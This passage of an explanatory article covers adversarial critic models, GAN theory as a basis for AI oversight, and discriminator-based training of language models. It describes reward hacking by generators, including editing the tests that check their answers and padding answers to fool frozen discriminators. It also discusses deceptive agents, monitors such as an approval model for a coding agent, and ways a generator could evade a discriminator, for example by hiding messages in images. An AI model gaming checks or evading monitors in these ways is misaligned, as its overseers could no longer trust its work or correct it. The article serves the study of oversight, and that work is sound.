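# Adversarial critic models that monitor and judge another model's outputs

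## What a critic model is and how the contest is set up

A critic model is an AI model that looks for flaws in the output of another model, called the generator. That output might be a computer program, a medical answer or a biography. In the adversarial version, developers train the two models against each other. The critic earns reward for each real flaw it finds, and the generator earns reward when the critic finds none. This setup descends from the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. A critic that is a language model can also state its objection in words, so a person or a test can check it.

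### Why people want one

People cannot read everything that models now write. The evidence is clearest for code, because software companies record who reviewed what. An engineer who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before the change goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which its technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI tools. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold over their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

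The share of changes that engineers reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that reversals are a coarse measure and miss many defects.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a much larger company. Some of them (roughly 250 to 300 per question) were asked to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding. 47% reported more reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted, and 19% reported fewer. For subtly incorrect code, 40% reported more and 26% reported fewer. Using AI for review does not clearly solve the problem. Developers who did so found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to use it.

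More time per item doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience to look for bugs that others had planted in model-written code. The reviewers could run the code and took about fifty minutes per example, but they still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the language models did. These were hard bugs, and McAleese and colleagues think that some people could beat the models. Reviewing may get harder over time, because a model's remaining mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

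### The parts, followed through one example

Suppose someone asks a generator for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or "None" if the list is empty. The generator writes a single line that divides the sum of the numbers by how many there are. This works unless the list is empty, in which case the code divides zero by zero and the program crashes.

The critic receives the request and the code, and must return a specific complaint. Here the complaint is a test that calls the function with an empty list. The critic doesn't have to repair the code or even state the right answer.

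Something outside both models then has to decide whether the complaint is correct. Here that can be a validator, a procedure that runs the function on the empty list and compares the result with that of a solution known to be good. The function crashes, so the complaint is upheld. If the request had never mentioned empty lists, running the code wouldn't show whether the crash was a bug or an acceptable way to tell the caller that an empty list has no average. A judge, either a person or a model, would have to decide what the requester wanted. A validator is often enough for a program, while an essay or a piece of medical advice mostly needs a judge.

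In *RLAC* (2025), a training method built on this arrangement, the validator's verdict determines both models' rewards. The verdict R is 1 if the code passes the critic's test and 0 if it fails. The generator receives R and the critic receives 1 − R, so the critic is rewarded only when the validator confirms a flaw. Training therefore pushes the generator to raise the average of R and the critic to lower it, which makes the contest a minimax game.

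Under these rules, the critic gets no points for a false complaint. If it had proposed the list [2, 4], the function would have returned 3 and the generator would have won the point. The drawback is that a flaw the critic never raises doesn't lower the generator's score, however serious it is, so the score depends on the critic's skill as well as the generator's own work.

The critic also has to adapt as the generator improves. Once the generator has learned to handle empty lists, a critic that keeps proposing them stops scoring and has to find other failures, such as a list of two numbers so large that their sum overflows although their average would not. In co-training, developers update both models in alternation, so that each adapts to the other. If they train the critic once and then leave it unchanged (a frozen critic), the generator only has to learn what that critic tends to flag.

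### Reward models and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the score comes from. A computer can supply the score for a sum or for a program with a thorough set of tests, but not for most writing.

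The usual substitute is a reward model, and Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, set out the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model then learns to give every response a score r, in such a way that the scores predict the picks according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

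Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that people pick A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its initial behavior. Without the penalty, the generator would exploit errors in the reward model's estimate of what people like. Unlike a critic, an ordinary reward model returns only a number, so there is no stated flaw to test.

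A generator that does exploit such errors is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines this as getting high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task, and *RH-Detect* (2026) uses the term similarly. If the validator for the averaging function only checked for crashes, a generator could wrap the whole calculation so that any error returns zero. The code would never crash, so it would win the point every time, but it would still be wrong about the empty list. The generator doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces whatever scored.

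In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a checking model ticking off items on a checklist written for each question. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, then marked the same answers against the same checklists. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Among items the checker had newly ticked, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often, a rejected item required two things and the answer contained only one.

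A stronger checker helped a lot, keeping the wrongly credited share between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend. But judges who compared answers without the checklist still preferred the model's answers from before this training. The checklists mostly rewarded completeness, and the answers became more complete but less factually accurate. The score can therefore be wrong because the checker misapplies the checklist or because the checklist leaves out something that matters. The panel also consists of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a better reference than the checker but don't call it the truth.

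### The other "critic" in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already used the word "critic" in a different sense. In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. If the critic estimates 0.4 and the actor receives 0.9, the actor did better than expected, and training makes the actions it took more likely. The critic is trained to make accurate estimates, isn't rewarded when the actor fails, and doesn't point out flaws.

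The critic that Ji and colleagues propose falls between the two meanings. It estimates reward and writes no criticism, as in the older usage, but it also works against the learner. The method favours a scoring function that fits the human comparisons and also scores the learner's current responses low relative to a set of reference responses. This pessimism is meant to keep the learner from getting credit for responses about which there is little data. Although the paper has "adversarial critic" in its title, the practical version of the algorithm has no separate critic, because Ji and colleagues rewrite the mathematics so that the learner's own probabilities take its place.

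### Three jobs for a critic

Even a critic that does name flaws can do quite different jobs, and arguments about critics often slide from one job to another.

The contest over the averaging function uses the critic as a training signal. Thousands of its complaints become rewards, and no person needs to read them. A critic can also help a human reviewer, who reads each complaint and judges whether it has merit. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early demonstration. People rating model-written answers found more flaws when they could see a model's critiques, and took about as long as they did without them.

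A monitor, by contrast, watches a generator in use and can raise an alarm or block an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. The company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. A separate model approves or denies each request to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

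*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a critic used in training and one that reviews code for people need different designs. The training critic can be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task. The reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended, and people start to ignore it if it is often wrong. A generator trained to satisfy that same reviewer may also pick up overcautious or stylised habits that make its work harder to review. This comes from experience building a product, and the paper reports no experiment that isolates it, but it fits what Mahmoud and colleagues found about generators and the checkers that reward them.

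### Counting a critic's mistakes

The Codex snapshot leaves open whether the seven denials were right, and whether a careful person would have stopped any of the 713 approved actions. Answering that takes a set of cases in which someone already knows the truth. Imagine 1,000 programs, 100 of them flawed, and a critic that flags 170:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
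| Critic passes it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real flaw, 80 of 170, or about 47%.

Precision depends on how common flaws are. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs are flawed, the same critic, with the same recall and false alarm rate, flags 8 flawed programs and 99 sound ones, and its precision drops to about 7%. Monitors often work under these conditions because the behaviour they look for is rare.

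Whether 7% is tolerable depends on what an alarm costs. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of showing someone a complaint as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug would waste ten hours, checking a complaint takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour, then each complaint saves about 3.7 hours on average at 47% precision. At 7% precision, each complaint loses about 0.7 hours, so the team would do better to switch the critic off. Developers can make a critic more selective, but this usually lowers recall. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

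Scoring a critic that names flaws also requires checking that it named the real flaw. The critic may flag a flawed program for the wrong reason, such as a variable name in a function that crashes on an empty list. If we counted only flagged programs, this would count as a success even though the critic didn't report the crash.

Two questions about such contests matter most. The first is whether the contest trains the generator to write functions that work or functions in which this particular critic finds nothing wrong. The second is how capable the critic has to be. A critic much weaker than the model it watches costs less to run, but a large capability gap, meaning a difference in skill at the task, may cause it to miss the flaws that matter.

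## The generative adversarial network as a model for AI oversight

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the critic is a discriminator, which scores how real each picture looks but doesn't identify its flaws. In theory, the contest between generator and discriminator ends with the generator making pictures that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. The GAN is therefore a natural case for studying whether a contest teaches a generator to do good work or only to satisfy its critic. However, the theory relies on a supply of real pictures, and people who supervise AI systems have no equally good supply of examples of correct behaviour.

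### The original contest

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns random numbers into a picture x. The discriminator sees some generated pictures and some real ones, and gives each a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Both networks play for one quantity:

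V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V, by giving high numbers to real pictures and low numbers to generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower V. The generator has no effect on the first average, so it can lower V only by making pictures that get high numbers. During co-training, the discriminator gets one or more small updates for each update to the generator.

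To see where this leads, hold the generator still and ask what the best discriminator would be. Write p_real(x) for how common the picture x is among real pictures, and p_gen(x) for how common it is among generated ones. Then x contributes p_real(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this sum is largest when

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

Suppose 60% of the real pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, while the generator draws cats 20% of the time and dogs 80% of the time. Each generated picture looks perfect, so only the proportions are wrong. The best discriminator gives a cat picture a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of being real and a dog picture 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33. Because cats score higher than dogs, the generator's next update makes it draw more cats. When it reaches 60% cats, both probabilities equal 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than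 chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues then put the best discriminator back into V and found that

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_real, p_gen)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap. In the example, V is about −1.21 (with natural logarithms), and it reaches its minimum of about −1.39 only when the generator's proportions match the real ones. A generator that faces the best possible discriminator is therefore learning to copy the real distribution, without anyone having to write down what makes a picture look real. The design is attractive for oversight because nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour either.

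The proof that GAN training converges assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator becomes optimal after every change to the generator, and that the generator changes in small steps. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee convergence without them.

### What goes wrong in training

The theory suggests training the discriminator as well as possible before each generator update. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this fails. The generator learns from the gradient, which measures how V would change if each of the generator's parameters changed slightly. If the discriminator gives 0 to every generated picture and to any slightly different picture, then no small change to the generator's parameters changes V, so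 the gradient is zero. The paper proves that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the discriminator approaches this perfect state.

A discriminator that perfectly separates real pictures from generated ones is easy to find, even when the generated pictures look good. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, and the generator's gradient shrank by a factor of up to 100,000 within 4,000 steps. Almost every arrangement of pixels is noise, and the few that look like photographs form a thin surface in the space of possible images. The generator's pictures form another thin surface, and the two hardly overlap even when they are very close. A sharp enough discriminator can therefore separate them completely,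 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum whether the generator is nearly right or far off. As one remedy, Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding random noise to both sets of pictures, which spreads out the surfaces until they overlap.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem early in training, when generated pictures are bad and easy to reject. They trained the generator to maximise log D(x) instead of minimising log(1 − D(x)). When D(x) is 0.01, a small rise in D(x) changes log D(x) about a hundred times as much as it changes log(1 − D(x)), so the generator gets a usable signal again. But Arjovsky and Bottou showed that these updates become erratic as the discriminator improves. They also showed that the new objective penalises the generator very heavily for producing unrealistic pictures but hardly at all for leaving out some kinds of picture.

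That imbalance encourages mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Mode collapse can also happen when developers keep training the generator without updating the discriminator. In the cats and dogs example, the discriminator gives cats 0.75 and dogs 0.33, so the generator does best by drawing only cats. Once updated, the discriminator gives cats 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 and dogs 1, because every dog it sees is now real. The generator then does best by drawing only dogs, the next discriminator update makes cats the better choice again, and the cycle can continue forever.

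This example has a stable point, with 60% cats and a discriminator that always answers 0.5, but two players who each make the best reply to the other's last move never reach it. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that the same thing can happen when the real data are three points spaced evenly around a circle, even though their generator could place three points and so copy the data exactly. When the generator started with all three points in one spot, it moved them as a group from near one real point to near another, round after round. Training each player against all of the other's earlier versions, not just the latest, helps to break such loops.

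Some games have no stable point, meaning a pair of choices that neither player would want to change. Rock, paper, scissors has none among fixed choices, because each one loses to another. Human players get around this by choosing at random, but a GAN trains one generator and one discriminator, which correspond to fixed choices. According to *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), a stable point exists whenever the generator can produce the real distribution exactly. When it can't, a stable point may or may not exist, and the paper proves that certain GAN variants have none.

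*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) links mode collapse to the lack of a guaranteed stable point in the game between generator and discriminator. The classical theorems that guarantee one place conditions on the shape of the value function V and on the range of choices, and neural networks generally don't meet them. The outcome can then depend on which network moves first. If the generator commits first, it should produce both cats and dogs when the training data contains both, because the discriminator will exploit whatever it leaves out. If the discriminator commits first, the generator can produce only the output that scores highest.

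### A person in place of the pictures

Applying this design to oversight requires a replacement for the real pictures. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the online reference site Arbital, uses a person's work. The person carries out a task, such as writing an explanatory document, and the generator attempts the same task. The discriminator guesses which result came from the person, and the generator scores when the guess is wrong.

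The essay's argument for safety is that nothing in this game rewards the generator for its effects on the world. If developers rewarded the generator for how much readers liked its documents, it might learn to manipulate those readers. Here its reward depends only on how closely it resembles the person. The person would also almost never take a catastrophic action, so a discriminator that can recognise one could treat it as evidence that the generator took it.

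Copying a person can be much harder than doing the task some other way, so the essay has the person adapt too, which the real pictures in an image-generating GAN can't do. In a video game, for example, the human player might sometimes collect a star, which the generator can't learn to do. The discriminator learns that any player who collects a star is human, so the generator loses no matter how well it plays otherwise. The human can fix this by leaving the stars alone while still playing for a high score. But the generator then learns only what both of them can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the generator can only crawl, the generator doesn't learn to move at all.

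In a finished system, the generator would usually act without a person's input. Occasionally, the system would pause before an action, ask a person what to do, and have the discriminator guess which action was the person's and which was the generator's. The generator would gain a point if the guess was wrong and lose one if it was right, and it would choose every action as if it were about to be checked.

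Such a contest can remove only the differences that the discriminator can detect. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example of a difference the discriminator can easily detect and one it might miss. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they get and the generator can't, the discriminator only has to check the finished grid, which is far easier than solving the puzzle. But if people supply photos of cat drawings and the generator supplies similar photos with a secret message hidden in the pixels, the discriminator may not detect the message. The generator then passes as a faithful imitator while doing something that no person did. Image GANs have a related weakness. Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can fool a discriminator of limited size while leaving out most of the variety in the real data.

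Some people who take imitation seriously still criticize it, even when there are no hidden messages. Arbital's *Against mimicry* considers the simplest version, an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that, and concludes that it is more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed.

### A fixed set of examples and an evaluator that keeps learning

A system trained by imitation is limited to what a person can demonstrate, perhaps with help from other AI systems. In a less restrictive arrangement, people would supply a fixed set of examples of good behaviour at the start. An evaluator, acting as the discriminator, learns from these examples, while an agent, acting as the generator, looks for behaviour that the evaluator wrongly approves. The agent's behaviour gives the evaluator a growing set of bad examples, and the two improve together.

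If any fixed evaluator fails once the agent is capable enough, the evaluator has to keep improving, and people can't improve their judgement as fast as developers can improve an agent. The evaluator would also get extra training to keep it slightly ahead of the agent. It couldn't be too far ahead, because experience with GANs shows that the two players need to stay roughly matched, as Arbital points out.

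Many different outcomes of adversarial training fit the same starting examples. Suppose every example shows an assistant giving someone a correct answer that pleases them. An evaluator that learned to approve correct answers would fit these examples as well as one that learned to approve pleasing answers. Training could settle on either, and nothing in the process favours the one people intended.

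The reply to this objection is that the agent produces an endless stream of bad examples, and each rules out some wrong idea of what people want. Image GANs lend this some support, since they start from noise and come close to a distribution that nobody can define. But their images also contain visible artefacts, so it is uncertain whether pressure from the agent would be enough for the evaluator to learn fully what people want.

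A more basic difficulty for this reply is that a bad example helps only if it really is bad. In a GAN, labelling takes no effort, because developers know which pictures the generator made and label all of those "fake". Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied what happens when the generator gets good. Its best pictures are still labelled "fake", and a discriminator that trains for long enough learns to recognise the particular real pictures in its collection and reject everything else. It then steers the generator towards those pictures instead of the wider variety they came from. A larger collection didn't fix this, but a penalty that smooths the discriminator's scores helped.

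The same mistake in oversight would produce an evaluator that accepts little beyond close copies of the starting examples and still labels an agent "bad" after the agent has learned to behave well. People could label the agent's behaviour instead, but the design was supposed to reduce the need for human judgement.

Mistakes are also more serious here than in image generation. If an image generator gets ahead of its discriminator for a while, it produces some bad pictures, but an agent that gets ahead of its evaluator might use the opportunity to make its lead permanent. It also isn't clear that "ahead" has a single meaning, because who wins can depend on the pairing, as in rock, paper, scissors. A trivial evaluator that rejects one particular program will stop that program every time, even if the same program can fool a far more sophisticated evaluator and almost any other program can fool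 the trivial one.

### A discriminator for deception

Developers could narrow the target to deception, since they can write labelled examples of it. They would collect tasks on which a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. For example, on some programming tasks, code that merely recognises the tests passes more of them than an honest attempt does. The discriminator would train on some of the collected tasks. The generator would train on others, receiving the ordinary score minus a penalty whenever the discriminator detected deception. Developers would then use the remaining tasks, which neither model had seen, to test whether the generator had become more honest.

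This gives the contest a reliable basis, but only for the kinds of deception that somebody thought to include. The main objection is that the generator can avoid the penalty either by no longer deceiving or by deceiving in ways that the discriminator misses. The difference hardly matters for pictures, which only need to look real, but it matters for answers because one that looks honest in every respect may still be a lie.

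Developers could let the discriminator read the generator's written reasoning or its internal activity. That would make deception harder to hide, but training would also reward reasoning that merely looks innocent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Chen et al., 2026) describes this as a general pattern. Each time developers improve an evaluator and train against it again, the model adapts, and it may conceal the unwanted behaviour instead of giving it up.

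### A judge in place of real examples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, built a contest that needs no collection of honest behaviour. They start from the observation that developers mostly reward AI agents for final results and don't check the steps that led to them. In their game, the generator carries out a task and earns a reward R for the part that the evaluator sees. A critic then reads the full record, including the generator's actions and their effects, and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed judge, which is a language model backed by some automatic checks, compares the report with the record and gives the critic a score v:

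- +c if the report correctly exposes a deception
- 0 if it correctly finds none
- −c if it is wrong, either because it makes a false accusation or because it misses a deception

The generator receives R − λv, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If a lie raises R from 0.6 to 1, c is 1, and the critic always catches the lie, then the generator receives less by lying than by not lying when λ is above 0.4.

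Li and colleagues prove that this game always has an equilibrium when the possible actions and reports are finite in number. Unlike in rock, paper, scissors, the players move in order. The critic sees what the generator did before it replies, so it has a best report for every possible record, and the generator has a best way to behave given those reports. They also prove that with a perfect judge, and a penalty that outweighs any gain from deception, every equilibrium is honest, meaning that the generator does not deceive and the critic would expose it if it did.

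The result still holds with an imperfect judge if the penalty remains large enough and the judge's average score for any report is off by less than c/2. For example, when the generator has been honest, the correct report should earn 0 and any other report −c. Errors of less than c/2 in the two scores can't close that gap, so the critic still does best by telling the truth.

This condition is demanding because it has to hold for every possible record. If the judge reliably misses one kind of deception, the guarantee fails, even if the judge is right about everything else. To penalise a critic for overlooking a deception, the judge also has to notice the deception without having it pointed out, which is harder than checking a complaint. The judge does the job that real pictures do in a GAN, and the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

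The problem of overly strong discriminators only partly applies to AI oversight. Li and colleagues update the critic faster than the generator to keep it close to its best response to the current generator, which in an image GAN would leave the generator with almost no gradient. Their generator is trained by reinforcement learning instead of a gradient passed back through the critic, so it can still learn from an excellent critic as long as some attempts are honest and others aren't. If every attempt earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce.

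Li and colleagues tested the method on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using role-playing, search-based question answering, and online shopping tasks. It did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in the role-playing tasks. In the search and shopping tasks, it did 15.3% and 39.8% better at succeeding without deception. The gains persisted when a notably less capable model served as the critic. These results are encouraging for a contest without real examples. But the models were much smaller than today's leading systems, and a judge that can follow what a small agent does may not be able to follow a stronger one.

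## Training a language model against a discriminator

An image GAN trains its generator by passing a gradient back from the discriminator's score through the image. This is possible because each pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and draws "cat". The discriminator receives only the word, not the percentages. If a small change to the parameters raises "cat" to 61%, the text usually stays the same, and there is no word a small step from "cat" toward "dog". Because the draw isn't differentiable, the gradient can't pass back through it to the model's parameters.

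Developers get around this problem with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a complete answer, and the discriminator's score for it serves as the reward. SeqGAN's developers trained a small text generator this way in 2017, and it learned to imitate the form of its training text. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea, which they called RLGAF, to pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their version of GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews from 8 of 10 openings.

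### Why equal scores teach nothing

Most of the recent methods use a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. The generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

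Suppose the generator writes four answers and the discriminator gives each a 0.02 probability of being a reference text. The average is also 0.02, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even if one answer is much better than the others. The same would happen if all four scored 0.98.

Suppose the scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. The discriminator still correctly rejects all four answers, but the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.017. The first three answers get an advantage of about −0.58 and the last gets 1.73, so the generator learns to write more like the last one. A language model can therefore still learn from a near-perfect discriminator, which would stall an image generator.

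However, dividing by the standard deviation stretches scores of 0.0200 and 0.0201 as far apart as scores of 0.2 and 0.9, even if the difference between the first two is noise.

### Imitating a stronger model

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator for distillation, which means training a small student model to behave like a larger teacher model. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Outsiders can collect its answers but not the probabilities behind them, so the student is usually trained to reproduce the answers word by word. In Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the paper's alternative, the student is the generator and the teacher's answers are the reference texts.

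The discriminator gives every answer a score D. Both models play for

V = average of −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. This is the formula that reward models use for human preferences, with the teacher's answer always in the role of the preferred one. If the teacher's answer leads by 2 points, σ is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to V. If the scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69. The discriminator learns to lower V by widening the gap, and the student learns to raise V by closing it. The student can affect only its own score, so D(student's answer) serves as its reward.

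The discriminator starts as a copy of the student's weights, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training begins with one warm-up pass through 200,000 prompts, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the student's. Two passes of adversarial training follow.

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained five students from two families of open models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the models' responses to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

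| Student | Before training | Plain imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also did better than plain imitation on three sets of questions from other sources, where imitation sometimes lowered the student's score. On one of them, imitation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. The student trained by imitation shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but still scored lower. Chi and colleagues think it had memorised the teacher's phrasing.

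The largest student scored higher than its teacher, which is a reason for caution about these scores. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt and then rated the student's answer against it for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Longer answers can score higher on detail, and this student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after plain imitation and 329 for the teacher. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to help choose which saved version of each model to report. Human raters preferred the GAD answers more than half the time in almost every comparison, and the alternative less than 30% of the time, so the gain doesn't come only from GPT-4o's preferences. But the raters only picked the better of two answers, and nobody counted factual errors.

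### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Chi and colleagues also tested a version without co-training. They trained a student by plain imitation, trained a discriminator to tell that student's answers from the teacher's, froze the discriminator, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. With co-training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

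A frozen discriminator has learned only to tell the teacher from one version of the student. Its training included no 1,300-token student answers, so nothing in that training prevents it from scoring them highly. Under co-training, those long answers would become training examples labelled "student", and their scores would soon fall. Some drift still remained with GAD, whose answers on the main test were about a third longer than the teacher's.

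Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe a different failure with a frozen model. They wanted a generator to write abstracts of biomedical papers without being told the field. In one version, the reward came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated. Its instructions said that the real abstracts were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic. When the reward came instead from a co-trained discriminator that wasn't told the field, the share of biomedical abstracts rose towards 100%. The variety of topics dropped at first and then returned to about its starting level.

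The frozen and co-trained discriminators also differed in other ways. Haiku was given instructions but not trained for the task, and its reward was 1 or 0, while the co-trained discriminator was a different model and gave a probability. The GAD experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of co-training, and its result is consistent with this one.

### Adding a validator

Some tasks have a validator that covers only part of what people want. A test can show that a program works, but it can't show that a programmer would be happy to maintain it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two signals in a method called VARL. The generator's reward is

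R = pass × D

where "pass" is 1 if the output passes the validator and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. A bug fix that fails its tests gets 0 however human it looks. One that passes gets 0.3 if D is 0.3 and 0.8 if D is 0.8.

Using D directly as the reward keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a working fix never earns less than a broken one, and no single answer can earn a reward large enough to destabilize training. Many older methods instead use log(D / (1 − D)), which is about −0.85 when D is 0.3. A working fix would then earn less than a broken one, and the generator would do better by failing.

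In the bug-fixing experiment, the reference texts were fixes that people had submitted to programming competitions. Reinforcement learning with the tests alone produced a generator that rewrote whole programs, against its instructions. VARL raised the share of successful fixes from 50% to 65%, about as high as training with the tests alone did, and its edits were about as small as the human ones.

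VARL also reduced reward hacking in a task called Countdown-Code. The generator has to combine three or four numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the test that checks the answer. When trained on the test result alone, it learned to edit the test. Damani and colleagues tried the usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the model's initial behaviour, but the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength. The penalty compares the models token by token, and an answer with an edited test can share most of its tokens with a legitimate one. With VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then dropped to about 1%, while the share of problems the generator actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Once edited tests became common in the generated answers, the discriminator could easily use them to recognise those answers, so answers with edited tests earned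 less reward.

This depends on what the references contain. They came from another model, o4-mini, and about 90% of them left the test unchanged. If most had doctored the test, training would not have pushed the discriminator to score an answer lower for doing so. Multiplying the two rewards also mattered. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, an answer that doctored the test still earned the full point for passing, and results on this task were worse.

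Short stories have no validator, so a language model compared each generated story with a human one, and its verdict replaced the validator's "pass". After training on the verdict alone, more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. VARL kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of the human stories. It also raised the share of generated stories that a stronger judge preferred to a human story, from 2% to 22%. The discriminator in this experiment read summaries of plot, style and tone. When it read the stories themselves, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short during training.

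*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator alongside the generator to score each slice of the generator's reasoning, which gives the generator feedback on individual steps. The discriminator also writes a short rationale, but only after it gives the score, and mainly to explain the score to human readers.

### Keeping the two models in balance

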